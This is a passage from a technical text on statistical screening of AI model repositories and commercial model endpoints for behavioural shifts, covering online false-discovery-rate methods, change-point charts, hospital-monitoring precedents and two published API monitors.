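Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2019) noticed that LORD uses some of its budget on testing models that really have shifted, although these can never become false flags. Their method, *SAFFRON*, estimates how much of the budget went to unshifted models, much as Storey's method estimates the number of null hypotheses. By default, an upload with a p-value of at most 0.5 uses none of the budget, and one with a higher p-value uses twice as much as it would under LORD. On average, an unshifted upload uses the same amount as under LORD, while a clearly shifted one uses almost none.

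The gain depends on how common real shifts are. Robertson and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests with a 5% target and real effects averaging three standard errors. SAFFRON found more of the real effects than LORD when over 5% of the tests had one, and more than BH when over half did. In the running example, only 1% of hypotheses are real shifts, so SAFFRON could save only about 1% of the budget.

All the evidence on these methods comes from simulations and other fields, and there seems to be no published use of them on a repository of AI models. The closest case is a growing database of results from mouse strains, each with one gene disabled. Robertson and colleagues ran several methods on 172,328 pairs of p-values from this database, in date order. In each pair, one p-value came from testing whether the disabled gene affected a trait, and the other from testing whether the effect differed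 by sex.

| Method | Gene effects found | Sex differences found |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35,575 | 20,887 |
| BH on the finished list | 12,907 | 2,084 |
| SAFFRON | 14,268 | 1,705 |
| ADDIS | 12,558 | 1,713 |
| LORD | 8,517 | 1,193 |
| Fixed cutoff of 0.0001 | 4,158 | 969 |
| Alpha-spending | 795 | 60 |

Nobody knows which of these findings are true, and the tests are not independent, so reporting more findings is not necessarily better. The second column is more relevant to a model screen because BH flagged only 1.2% of the hypotheses there. Online testing kept more than half of BH's discoveries with LORD and about four-fifths with SAFFRON.

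With the 3-point margin, SAFFRON would deduct double from the error budget for the 95% or so of unshifted models whose p-values exceed 0.5. ADDIS discards those p-values without deducting anything and, in effect, doubles the rest, so only about one in 20 unshifted uploads would use any budget. In the simulation by Robertson and colleagues, where the true effects of null cases were slightly negative, ADDIS beat SAFFRON except when real effects were very common. ADDIS is the natural choice for a screener who uses a margin, provided the tests are close to independent.

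### Siblings and late results

Uploads from one family share the root's sampling error, so their tests are not independent. Fisher (2022), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON*, proves that both methods still control the FDR if the dependence is positive and local. "Local" means that each p-value is independent of the results used to set its cutoff. If a developer uploads 30 versions of a model together, the screener can meet the locality condition by setting all 30 cutoffs from flags made before that batch.

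That does not help if the screener measured the root only once and uses the same answers all year. The shared error then makes the tests of derivatives uploaded months apart dependent. Collecting fresh answers from the root for each day's batch would remove most of this dependence. Without fresh answers, LOND is safer because its guarantee covers positive dependence between any uploads, but it has substantially less power.

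The danger may be small in practice for one-sided tests. Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of medical trials in which many treatments shared one control group, and LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS all stayed within their targets. But in other simulations, with correlated two-sided tests and few real effects, SAFFRON exceeded its target, and the excess grew as the number of tests rose from 100 to 1,000.

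Results can also arrive out of order, since a large model may take days to test while small ones take minutes. Robertson and colleagues describe *asynchronous* versions of LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS, which fix the cutoff when a test starts and allow for uncertainty about tests still running. The screener gets results sooner, but the cutoffs are often stricter, so the screener finds fewer shifts.

### Quiet spells, floods and old flags

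After a long run of unshifted uploads, the budget is almost gone and the cutoff is close to zero. This is called *alpha-death*, which *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) describes as the biggest practical problem in its field. The table of LORD's earnings shows that after a quiet month, each old flag adds only about 4 in 100 million to the cutoff.

More prompts can make shifts detectable even at a cutoff of 4 in 100 million. At that cutoff, a test with 2,150 prompts on each side has about a 34% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, and a test with about 3,400 has an 80% chance. Running 3,400 prompts on each of 2,500 daily uploads takes 8.5 million answers a day for a single trait, so this is practical only for the traits that matter most.

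A flood of near-identical harmless uploads can use up the budget faster. If 10,000 copies arrive after the 1,000th upload, the next model's LOND cutoff is 121 times lower with the inverse-square shares, or 12 times lower with the slower ones. Someone who wanted to hide a modified model could upload the copies first. The screener can defend against this by testing only one copy from each group of duplicates, or by giving each account its own small budget. The rule for skipping uploads can use their weights or descriptions, but not their p-values.

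Many shifted models arriving together loosen the cutoff instead, as inherited shifts did with BH. If a LOND screen with 20 flags then flags 400 models with inherited shifts, its cutoff becomes about 20 times looser for all later tests. Ramdas and colleagues call this *piggybacking*. The FDR over the whole history stays within its target, but the share of recent flags that are false can rise far above it.

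Their remedy for both problems is *decaying memory*, which multiplies the weight of every past flag by a factor δ below 1 at each new upload. The FDR becomes the expected ratio of weighted false flags to all weighted flags. At 2,500 uploads a day, a δ of 0.99999 halves a flag's weight in about four weeks. The error budget gained from old flags shrinks at the same rate, which limits piggybacking. After a period with few or no flags, the screener can stop testing until the old flags have almost no weight, then restart with a full error budget.

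A repository can hardly stop testing for weeks, so the anomaly detection paper changes LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS to keep their cutoffs from sinking towards zero. The changed methods control a weaker, "smoothed" error rate, which adds a constant to the number of flags so that a lone false flag counts as less than 100%. Some weakening of this kind is unavoidable, because if nothing shifts for long enough and the cutoff never falls below some minimum, a false flag will eventually occur and will be the only recent flag.

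Decaying memory suits a list of current warnings but is a poor fit for a permanent public record, because more than 10% of all flags ever made can be false.

### Batches and deadlines

Much of the lost power comes from having to decide immediately. If the screener can wait until the evening, they can use an online batch method, which runs a version of BH on each day's uploads and carries the error budget over to the next day. Robertson and colleagues explain that this method is equivalent to ordinary BH if there is only one batch, and to LORD if every batch contains a single upload. It has more power than fully online testing and controls the FDR within each batch.

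Fisher (2021), in *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"*, offers a more flexible compromise. Each upload gets a preliminary verdict, which the screener can change from "no flag" to "flag" until a deadline, for example a week after arrival. After every upload, the screener finds the longest list on which each model that is still open has a p-value of at most

α × γᵢ × (length of the list).

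Flags whose deadlines have passed stay on the list and count towards its length.

Suppose Monday's ten models have equal shares, so the limit is 0.01 times the length of the list, and the first three to arrive have p-values of 0.028, 0.024 and 0.002. LOND compares each with 0.01 and flags only the third. With deadlines, if the third model arrives while the first two are still open, the method flags all three, because a list of three has a limit of 0.03 and all three p-values are below it. The method gives the same result as BH if every model stays open until the end of the day, and is identical to LOND if every deadline is immediate.

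Unlike daily reruns of BH, this method never withdraws a flag, because the shares do not change when more models arrive. A developer may still receive bad news a few days late.

Fisher compared the two approaches in simulations of 3,000 tests, in batches of 10, 100 or 1,000. Batch BH generally found the most real effects, followed by the deadline method, with little difference between them in the largest batches. But when tests within a batch were correlated, batch BH exceeded its FDR target. A version of batch BH designed for positive dependence kept its FDR guarantee but found fewer effects than the deadline method in every setting. The deadline method therefore looks like the better choice for batches with many siblings.

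### E-values for unknown dependence

*Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) gives a version of LOND, called e-LOND, that is valid under any dependence. It uses the same cutoffs and flags an upload when its e-value is at least 1/cutoff. With the slower shares, the 1,000th upload needs an e-value of about 280,000 if there are no earlier flags, and about 13,000 after 20 flags.

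The alternative for p-values, r-LOND, applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction to LOND, which lowers the cutoff for the 1,000th upload by a factor of about 7.5. Xu and Ramdas found e-LOND more powerful in simulations, but they derived their p-values from e-values. The ranking can change with ordinary p-values from a fixed number of prompts. In the running example with 2,150 prompts and no earlier flags, LOND has about a 69% chance of detecting a real shift in the 1,000th upload, compared with about 53% for r-LOND and 49% for e-LOND with a likelihood ratio as the e-value.

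E-values let the screener stop a test early, and they are more attractive when the screener does so. E-LOND then remains valid even though tests of different models overlap in time.

Newer methods recover some of the lost power. Xu and colleagues describe two improvements on e-LOND that always flag at least as many hypotheses. The "closed" version's computing time grows with the square of the number of past uploads, so it becomes slow after a few thousand. The "donation" version's time grows only with the logarithm of that number, which makes it the practical choice for a large repository. *e-GAI* (2025) adapts alpha-investing to e-values.

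### How long to wait

The choice depends first on what a flag triggers. A website that blocks downloads until a model passes its test must decide instantly and accept lower statistical power. A researcher who publishes a weekly report gains nothing by deciding within minutes. For a public warning label, a deadline of a few days seems a reasonable compromise, since a late label still protects most future users.

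How often real shifts occur matters almost as much. If 25 of each day's 2,500 uploads have shifted and the screener uses 2,150 prompts, running BH separately each day gives about 24 true flags and three false ones per day. The combined list stays about 10% false, so the screener doesn't need to carry a budget from day to day. But if a dangerous trait shifts in only one upload a month, the same routine produces about 45 false flags a year and at most 12 true ones. For such a trait, the screener needs an online batch or deadline method that carries the budget over, and enough prompts for a real shift to pass a very strict cutoff.

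Online methods are a poor choice for short lists of hypotheses. Robertson and colleagues describe lists of fewer than about 1,000 as difficult, and illustrate the problem with seven treatments from a prostate cancer trial. With a 5% target and room for 20 treatments, BH found two effective treatments, an equal split of the budget found one, and LORD found none. Someone following a few dozen releases from one developer would do better to wait for all of them and run BH, or to divide the budget equally if each decision is urgent.

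## Watching the same models over time for a change

When a screener measures the same models repeatedly, as a commercial service requires, the measurements of one trait in one model form a *stream*. A stream's *change point* is the unknown time when the stream starts to behave differently. The screener wants to flag each changed stream soon after its change point, without flagging unchanged ones.

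Suppose the screener in the running example measures all 100,000 pairs of model and trait every week, using 538 new answers from the model and 538 from its reference. A pair's weekly z-scores vary around zero if nothing has changed, and around 2.49 if the rate of the behaviour has risen from 10% to 15%.

The oldest method tests each week separately. A z-score cutoff of 3.66 limits false alarms in an unchanged stream to an average of one every 8,000 weeks. A changed stream exceeds the cutoff in only 12% of weeks, so detection takes about eight weeks on average. The method is slow because it does not use evidence from earlier weeks.

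### CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts charts

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a review of the field, describe two standard charts that accumulate evidence. Both use the likelihood ratio L for a five-point rise against no change, calculated from the week's z-score:

L = exp(2.49z − 3.10).

The CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the logarithms of these ratios and never falls below zero:

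W (this week) = max(0, W (last week) + log L).

The Shiryaev-Roberts chart adds one to last week's value and multiplies by the new ratio:

M (this week) = (M (last week) + 1) × L.

Both start at zero. Here are six weeks of one stream, with a change point at week 4:

| Week | z-score | L | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.007 |
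| 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 18 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 79 | 6.6 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 29 | 10.0 | 44,000 |

With a cutoff of 8,000 (logarithm 9.0), both charts raise an alarm in week 6. A plain sum of the logarithms would be only 2.8 by then, because the first two weeks were strong evidence against a change. The charts avoid this by allowing for a change that starts in any week.

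To compare the charts, suppose a new gambler like the one in the discussion of e-values arrives every week with one dollar and bets from then on that the model has changed. The Shiryaev-Roberts chart adds up all the gamblers' money, while CUSUM tracks only the logarithm of the richest gambler's money.

### Run length and delay

The *average run length* (ARL) is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a Shiryaev-Roberts chart, the ARL in weeks is at least the cutoff. In an unchanged stream, L has an expected value of one, so the chart's expected value grows by one a week. Its expected value at the alarm then equals the expected number of weeks until the alarm. The alarm is raised only when the chart reaches the cutoff, so that expected number of weeks is at least the cutoff. The same bound holds for CUSUM.

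The *detection delay* is the time from the change point to the alarm. Halme and Koivunen give an approximation for high cutoffs:

delay ≈ log(ARL) / I,

where I is the average log evidence that a changed stream gains each week. In the example, I is 2.49²/2, or about 3.1 units. With an ARL of 8,000 weeks, the delay is 9.0/3.1, or about three weeks, compared with eight for the method that judges each week separately. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five days, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the ARL.

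The size of the shift matters much more. Halving it cuts the weekly evidence to about a quarter, even with a chart designed for the smaller shift. A chart designed for a five-point rise gains no evidence on average from a rise of 2.5 points, since log L is positive only when the z-score exceeds half of 2.49. The screener can run Shiryaev-Roberts charts for several sizes of shift on the same stream and average them, which preserves the bound on the ARL. With three charts, the log of the average is at most log 3, or 1.1 units, below the log of the highest chart. That difference equals two or three days of evidence for a five-point rise.

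The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts charts is less important. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen with equal average run lengths, CUSUM had the shorter worst-case delay, while Shiryaev-Roberts detected late changes faster.

### 100,000 charts at once

With an average run length (ARL) of 8,000 weeks, an unchanged stream raises a false alarm about once every 150 years. Across 100,000 unchanged streams, that averages 100,000/8,000, or 12.5, false alarms a week and 650 a year. If 100 streams really change during the year and the charts detect all of them, 87% of the alarms are false.

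The obvious remedy is to raise the cutoff for every chart. Choosing the new cutoff requires an error rate for the whole set of streams, but the FDR is hard to use with charts of this kind. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR of one.

If no stream ever changes, the first alarm is still certain to come eventually, because the expected time to it is finite. A screener who waits for that alarm and then publishes the list will always publish 100% false flags. A longer ARL delays the list without making it more accurate.

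The worst case requires that alarms determine when the screener reports. A screener who reports on dates fixed in advance can keep the FDR low on each date. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, do this by converting each chart's value at each time step into a p-value, the probability that an unchanged model's chart would be at least as high by then. They then apply BH to the p-values from all the charts.

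Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated this method on 100 unchanging streams with a 5% target. At steps 100, 200 and 400, the FDR was between 4.7% and 5.4%. When they instead stopped at the first alarm, the FDR was 91%. Stopping at the first alarm is closer to how people would use the method, because most screeners would want to report when something appears on the list.

### Error over patience and e-d-BH

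Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called *error over patience* (EOP), which allows more error the longer the screener expects to watch:

EOP = the highest possible value of (error rate when monitoring stops) / (expected monitoring time).

"Highest possible" covers every pattern of changes and every stopping rule with a finite expected duration, including "stop at the first alarm". If the EOP for the FDR is at most α, a screener who expects to watch for up to B weeks has an FDR of at most αB. To keep the FDR at or below 10% over an expected 52 weeks, the screener has to set α to 0.10/52, or about 0.0019.

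This limit also implies a minimum ARL. If no stream changes, the expected wait for the first flag anywhere in the screen is at least 1/α, or 520 weeks. The limit also gives a minimum wait when some streams do change. If the screener waits for five flags and at most two streams ever change, at least three-fifths of the flags are false, so the expected wait is at least 312 weeks.

To control the EOP, the screener needs an *e-detector* for each stream. This is a nonnegative running measure of evidence that starts at zero and whose expected value grows no faster than monitoring time while nothing has changed. The Shiryaev-Roberts chart is one, and so is CUSUM without the logarithm. The e-d-BH procedure sorts the K e-detectors every week, finds the largest r for which the r-th highest value is at least

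K / (αr),

and flags the top r streams.

The proof is the same as for e-BH, except that an unchanged stream's expected value can be as high as the expected monitoring time instead of one. The FDR is therefore at most α times the expected monitoring time.

For 100,000 streams and α = 0.10/52, the cutoff is 52 million divided by the number of streams flagged. At 3.1 units of log evidence a week, the approximate delays are:

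| Streams flagged together | Cutoff for each | Weeks to flag a five-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52,000,000 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 5,200,000 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 520,000 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 52,000 | 3.5 |

With the correction, a single shift takes about six weeks to flag, and 100 simultaneous shifts take about four. An uncorrected chart with an average run length (ARL) of 8,000 weeks takes three. The correction therefore delays detection by one to three weeks, but it removes nearly all of the 650 false alarms a year.

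Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that, for independent streams of normally distributed data, e-d-BH has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same error limit, to a first approximation, as α approaches zero. Evidence from other streams can lower the cutoff for a given stream, but it cannot show that the stream has changed.

A margin lengthens the delays. With a three-point margin, a five-point rise exceeds the margin by only one standard error, so a lone shift takes about 36 weeks to flag. Bringing the delay back to six weeks requires about 3,360 prompts per side each week, the same number that gave 80% power in a single test with that margin.

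The cutoff also stays low while earlier flags remain on the list. If 100 streams shifted in spring and still have high values, a stream that shifts in autumn needs a value of only about 520,000 to be flagged. This is the piggybacking seen with online testing, and it also makes unchanged streams easier to flag. A screener who expects many inherited shifts should use one stream for each inherited shift, or keep the same rule but fix the cutoff at K/α. Dandapanthula and Ramdas call the fixed version e-d-Bonferroni, and it limits the expected number of false flags over 52 weeks to 0.1.

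### The simulations

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared these rules on 100 independent streams over 400 steps. The changed streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101, and the error budget was 5%. The separate charts in the table below are Shiryaev-Roberts charts. Their cutoff of 8,000 accounts for the 400 steps but not for the number of streams. Each delay is the average number of steps until 80% of the changed streams were flagged at the same time.

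| Method | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 0.970 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| e-d-BH | 0.031 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 0.031 | 103.8 | 112.0 |

When half of the streams changed, e-d-BH took only nine steps longer than the separate charts and reduced the chance of a false alarm from 97% to 3%. When ten streams changed, it took 23 steps longer.

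They also tested Bayesian rules, which calculate the probability that each stream has changed. For one rule, they applied the Bayesian FDR procedure at every step with a 5% target, assuming that half of the streams would change at some point. When nothing changed, the FDR of its first report was 95%. The rule could flag a single stream as soon as that stream's estimated probability of having changed reached 95%, and with 100 streams and 400 steps, at least one nearly always reached that threshold by chance.

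When the simulated changes did follow the rule's assumptions, its FDR was 3.8%, and its first report came 26 steps after the first change, compared with 53 steps for e-d-BH. A provider with years of records on its own updates might supply assumptions that accurate, but someone watching for a rare and dangerous shift has no such records and should avoid the rule.

All these results come from artificial data. The main comparison also used independent streams, but e-d-BH kept its FDR well below 5% in another test with heavy-tailed data and a correlation of 0.5 between streams.

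### Watching without an end date

A budget of 10% over 52 weeks has to be renewed every year. A screener who wants a single guarantee that covers indefinite monitoring has two options.

One option is to divide each Shiryaev-Roberts value by the number of weeks so far and apply e-BH at 10%. The cutoff for a lone flag then rises steadily, from 10 million in week 10 to 52 million in week 52 and 520 million after ten years. This controls the FDR at any date fixed in advance, but not at a date chosen because of the data. In the simulations above, the FDR at the first alarm was 5.9%, slightly above the 5% target.

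The other option controls the ordinary FDR at any stopping time. The gambler who arrives in week j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars instead of one dollar. The gamblers' starting amounts then add up to at most one dollar, however long the watch lasts, and the cutoff for a lone flag falls to 1 million. If no stream ever changes, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

Late changes take longer to detect because the later gamblers start with less. In the running example, a lone shift takes about 6.8 weeks to flag if it begins in week 40 and 8.5 weeks if it begins in week 500. Halme and Koivunen expect long delays from guarantees this strong, and they are right when the evidence is weak. A changed stream in the simulations gained only 0.125 units of evidence per step, so a change at step 40 would take about 59 extra steps to detect. The running example gains 3.1 units a week,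 which keeps the extra delay small enough that the stronger guarantee seems worth having when monitoring has no planned end.

### Small errors, week after week

Charts are more sensitive than single tests to measurement errors because they multiply the evidence from many weeks. Suppose the z-scores of unchanged streams have a standard deviation of 1.3, as in the earlier example of overdispersion, instead of 1. The weekly factor L then has an expected value of about 8.5 instead of 1, and the e-detector's guarantee no longer holds. Even with the cutoff of 52 million, 100,000 unchanged charts would raise roughly 28 false alarms a year instead of almost none. The screener therefore has to divide the z-scores by a standard deviation estimated from repeat measurements before computing L.

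An imprecise baseline does more damage. The example assumes fresh answers from the reference every week, but an earlier version of a commercial service can't give any. If its original measurement used 538 answers and came out too low by chance, every later week looks like a rise. In about 3,900 of 100,000 unchanged streams, the baseline would be low enough for the log evidence to drift upwards indefinitely, so those streams are certain to raise a false alarm eventually. With ten times as many baseline answers, this almost never happens.

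English hospitals had the same problem with targets for MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals, that had 37 cases one year and 23 the next. The second year became the baseline for its reduction targets. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target each time, although its underlying rate had probably changed little.

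Errors that many streams share can also invalidate the charts. Dandapanthula and Ramdas allow dependence between streams, but they require L to have an expected value of at most one given everything known so far about all the streams. When hundreds of derivatives are compared with one old set of answers from their base, the first week's results show whether those answers scored too low. If they did, L will be predictably too high for every derivative in the second week. Collecting fresh answers from the base each week prevents this, even though the derivatives' results within a week remain correlated.

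The screener does not need to know the exact distribution of the scores. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also use a factor of 1.5 when an observation is positive and 0.5 when it is negative. These factors work for any distribution that is symmetric around zero before the change. The gambler who bet on disagreements between two models used the same factors, so that gambler's e-value of 111 would count as one week's L, or 4.7 units of log evidence.

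### Models that join, leave or recover

The set of models being watched rarely stays the same for a year. Developers delete models and upload new ones, and a screener may stop measuring a model after flagging it. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) presents a method for this called SHEREF. It updates the Shiryaev-Roberts value of each stream measured that week, leaves the others unchanged, divides all the values by the number of weeks so far and applies e-BH. For a fixed set of streams, this is the same as the rising cutoff described above.

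The number of streams in the cutoff, K, becomes the maximum number the screener measures in any one week, so it does not grow as models are added and retired. The screener may use past results to decide which streams to measure, but not future ones.

Lee and colleagues simulated 100 active streams over 30 steps, replacing every flagged stream with a new one. With a 10% target, the FDR never exceeded 1.3% at any step, so the basic method is very cautious. A boosted version had a higher FDR (8.1%), still within the target, and roughly halved the total time that changed streams went undetected. It assumes that the data are independent over time and positively dependent between streams. Both versions require knowing the distributions before and after a change, which is a strong assumption for AI models.

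Skipping streams could save a lot of money, because measuring every stream weekly takes 53.8 million answers a week from the monitored models alone. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for measuring one stream until its CUSUM returns to zero or reaches the cutoff, then moving to the next.

Suppose the screener visits each stream every ten weeks and follows this rule. In 89% of cases, an unchanged stream's CUSUM is at zero after a single measurement, and the average visit takes about 1.14 measurements. The total number of answers falls to about a ninth, or 6 million a week. A changed stream waits five weeks on average for its next visit, and in about one case in eight its CUSUM falls back to zero and it has to wait for another round. The delay for a lone shift roughly doubles, from 6 to 12 weeks. Needing fewer answers seems worth the longer delay for most traits, though not for the most dangerous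 ones.

Models can also recover, for example when a provider withdraws a faulty update. Gandy and Lau designed their charts for hospitals, which cannot close at every alarm and may get worse and better several times. Their CUSUM continues without restarting after an alarm and signals for as long as it stays above the cutoff. It has a cap so that it can fall quickly. In one example, the data were shifted from step 20 to step 60. The capped chart signalled from step 33 to step 66, while the same chart without a cap continued until step 86. A chart that restarted after each alarm gave four separate alarms and no sign that the shift had ended.

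False flags are harder to define when models can recover. Gandy and Lau count a flag as false only if the model has been normal ever since its chart was last at zero, and their method controls the FDR under that definition. If a model recovered last week but its chart has not yet returned to zero, a flag on it does not count as false. Most readers would assume a stricter definition, in which any flag on a currently normal model is false. Gandy and Lau say their method does not control the FDR under that stricter definition.

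The guarantee for e-d-BH has similar gaps. Dandapanthula and Ramdas allow only one change per stream. They evaluate the current list of flags, and an archive of every flag ever raised may have a higher share of false ones. They leave repeated changes and the permanent removal of flagged streams to future work.

Some changes end before the evidence is strong enough for a flag. An update that raises compliance by five points and is withdrawn after three weeks produces about 9 units of log evidence, half of what a lone flag needs. To catch such a change, the screener would have to collect more answers each week.

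### Alarms for the whole screen

A provider may update all its models on the same day, or one update may slightly change many traits of one model. A *global alarm* detects a change among the streams without identifying which ones changed. Sum-CUSUM, the simplest version, adds the CUSUM values of all the streams and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared Sum-CUSUM with e-d-BH on 50 streams, setting both to an ARL of about 1,000 steps. When 25 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, Sum-CUSUM raised an alarm after 8 steps on average and e-d-BH after 27. With only five changed streams, the delays were 37 and 44 steps. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations with 100 streams, some other global methods were fastest when very few streams changed, and some when most did.

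The ARL is an average, so two methods with the same ARL can differ in how often they raise an early false alarm. In one comparison, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 steps was about 3% for e-d-BH and Sum-CUSUM and about 9% for two other global methods.

A global alarm could work well for a single commercial model measured on 20 traits. It would quickly show that the provider had changed something, and the screener could then collect more answers on every trait to find out what. Across many providers, a global alarm is more likely to mean that the screener's own AI judge or prompt format has changed. The alarm is therefore a useful check on e-d-BH, whose cutoff would fall just as such a change produced thousands of false flags.

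### Gradual drift

The charts assume a sudden change, but a provider that updates a model often may change its behavior a little each time. Suppose the compliance rate rises by a quarter of a point every week. A chart designed for a five-point rise accumulates no evidence on average for the first ten weeks, until the increase passes 2.5 points. The evidence then builds quickly, and e-d-BH flags the stream after about 20 weeks, when the total increase reaches five points. A chart designed for a smaller shift would flag it earlier.

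As before, this works only with a fixed reference. With a baseline updated every month, the difference would never grow beyond about one point.

A provider that monitors real conversations has a harder task. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed models need alarms on scores such as refusal rates, calibration and unsafe answers, but points out that the baseline can move. Users change what they ask, so a rise in refusals may mean only that more people are asking for things the model should refuse. The documents and tools that the model relies on also change, and consecutive scores may depend on each other because users respond to earlier answers. Xie's article is a position paper without experiments, so it does not show how well any chart works under these conditions. An outside screener avoids much of the problem by sending the same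 prompts every week, but learns less about how the model behaves with real users.

### Lessons from English hospitals

English health regulators have run charts on this scale for years. Marshall, Best and colleagues (2004) made an early proposal in *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units*. They identified two problems with extending charts from one hospital to many. Hospitals differ for many small, unrecorded reasons other than poor care, and testing many hospitals over many periods produces false alarms. They widened the expected variation to allow for the differences between hospitals (overdispersion) and used the FDR to deal with the false alarms. They applied the method to annual death rates at 169 hospital trusts.

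In 2007 the national regulator began monitoring deaths in about 1,200 patient groups at 160 trusts, potentially some 200,000 CUSUM charts. Spiegelhalter and colleagues, who helped develop the system, report that it raised about 30 alerts a quarter. If nothing had changed, about 200 of 200,000 charts would still be past the system's p-value cutoff of 0.001 at any time. The regulator merged rare conditions into larger groups, which probably explains much of the difference.

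The regulator had considered a cutoff that controlled the FDR, but such a cutoff moves with the data, which the statisticians found hard to justify to the public. Controlling the FDR at 10% had usually given a cutoff near 0.001, so they fixed it there. A public screen of AI models that used e-d-BH would face the same objection, since a developer could be flagged partly because other developers' models had changed. The fixed cutoff of e-d-Bonferroni is easier to defend, and in the running example it flags 100 simultaneous shifts only about a week and a half later than e-d-BH.

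Many alerts had harmless explanations. For 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator checked whether the way hospitals recorded their data or an unusual mix of patients could explain them, then pursued 42 with the trusts. In 2009–2010, about 30% of the alerts it handled led to a plan for improvement. An FDR target of 10% limits only the false alarms that arise by chance, so a real difference with a harmless cause still counts as a true discovery.

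Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients, and charts of his patients' deaths could have exposed him earlier. But when researchers tried such charts on other doctors, many had apparently high death rates, often for the harmless reason that they looked after elderly people in care homes.

The choice of baseline determined which problems the charts could find. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe charts that compare a trust with its own past, with the average trust, or with a level that is "just tolerable". A chart that compares a trust only with its own past never flags one that has always performed badly. In the published discussion of their paper, Ian Hunt asked whether the system could detect moderate, developing or chronic problems, since power falls as the number of charts grows. A screener who compares a commercial model only with its own past will likewise miss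 a model that has always behaved badly, and so also needs a fixed standard, such as 15% compliance.

People can also take a long time to act on a correct alarm. Mid Staffordshire, a trust later found to have had sustained excess deaths, had been triggering alerts for several conditions since mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed errors in how it coded its records, and the regulator did not open an investigation until March 2008. That delay was far longer than the week or two that separates most of the charting methods in the running example. A screener who watches for dangerous shifts should therefore decide in advance how long a provider has to explain an alarm, and how many alarms on different traits will trigger an investigation regardless of the explanation.

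## Confirming flagged shifts and estimating what was missed

Several monitors watch commercial models for changes, but nobody knows what share of their alarms is false. Only the provider can confirm whether a model changed, and providers seldom do. A screener therefore has to check each flagged shift with new data and use a separate method to estimate how many shifts it missed.

### Two monitors of live endpoints

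In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 *endpoints* from ten providers every hour for over four months. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves one model. The researchers sent each one the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply. Some providers return the log probabilities, or *logprobs*, of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Logprobs fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process many users' requests together. The test therefore averages each token's logprob within each of two sets of replies, then averages the absolute differences between the two sets across all tokens.

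Checking an endpoint every hour with the logprob test would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. In experiments on small open models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its main limitation is that it needs logprobs, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to hundreds of models, return them.

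A permutation test can turn the difference into a p-value, but an uncorrected 5% cutoff would have produced too many false alarms to be useful. The endpoints joined at different times and were observed for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly tests. If nothing had changed, about 18,800 of those tests would have raised false alarms on average. Successive tests share most of their data, so the false alarms would have come in clusters, but clustering doesn't change the average number.

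Chauvin and colleagues used two thresholds instead. They compared each window of 24 replies with the next and reported a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This left 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

This rule's false alarm rate is unknown. If the differences followed a normal curve, one of 12 standard deviations would practically never occur by chance. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, we can guarantee only that 375,000 tests would produce at most about 2,600 false alarms on average. The actual number is probably much closer to zero, but we can't tell from the data how close.

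The providers xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A second monitor works without logprobs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for *border inputs*, prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero, a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make one of the two tokens disappear from the answers. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days, sending up to five border inputs three times each per day. Hourly checks with the same sampling would cost only about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

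With only three answers per prompt, two equally likely tokens will not always both appear. All three answers will be the same a quarter of the time, leaving the other token missing. If an alarm went off for every missing token, five border inputs would produce at least one alarm on 76% of days (1 − 0.75⁵) even if nothing had changed. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each day's answers were from the original ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. The rule cannot detect a change that lasts less than four days, or one in the first or last few days of the trial.

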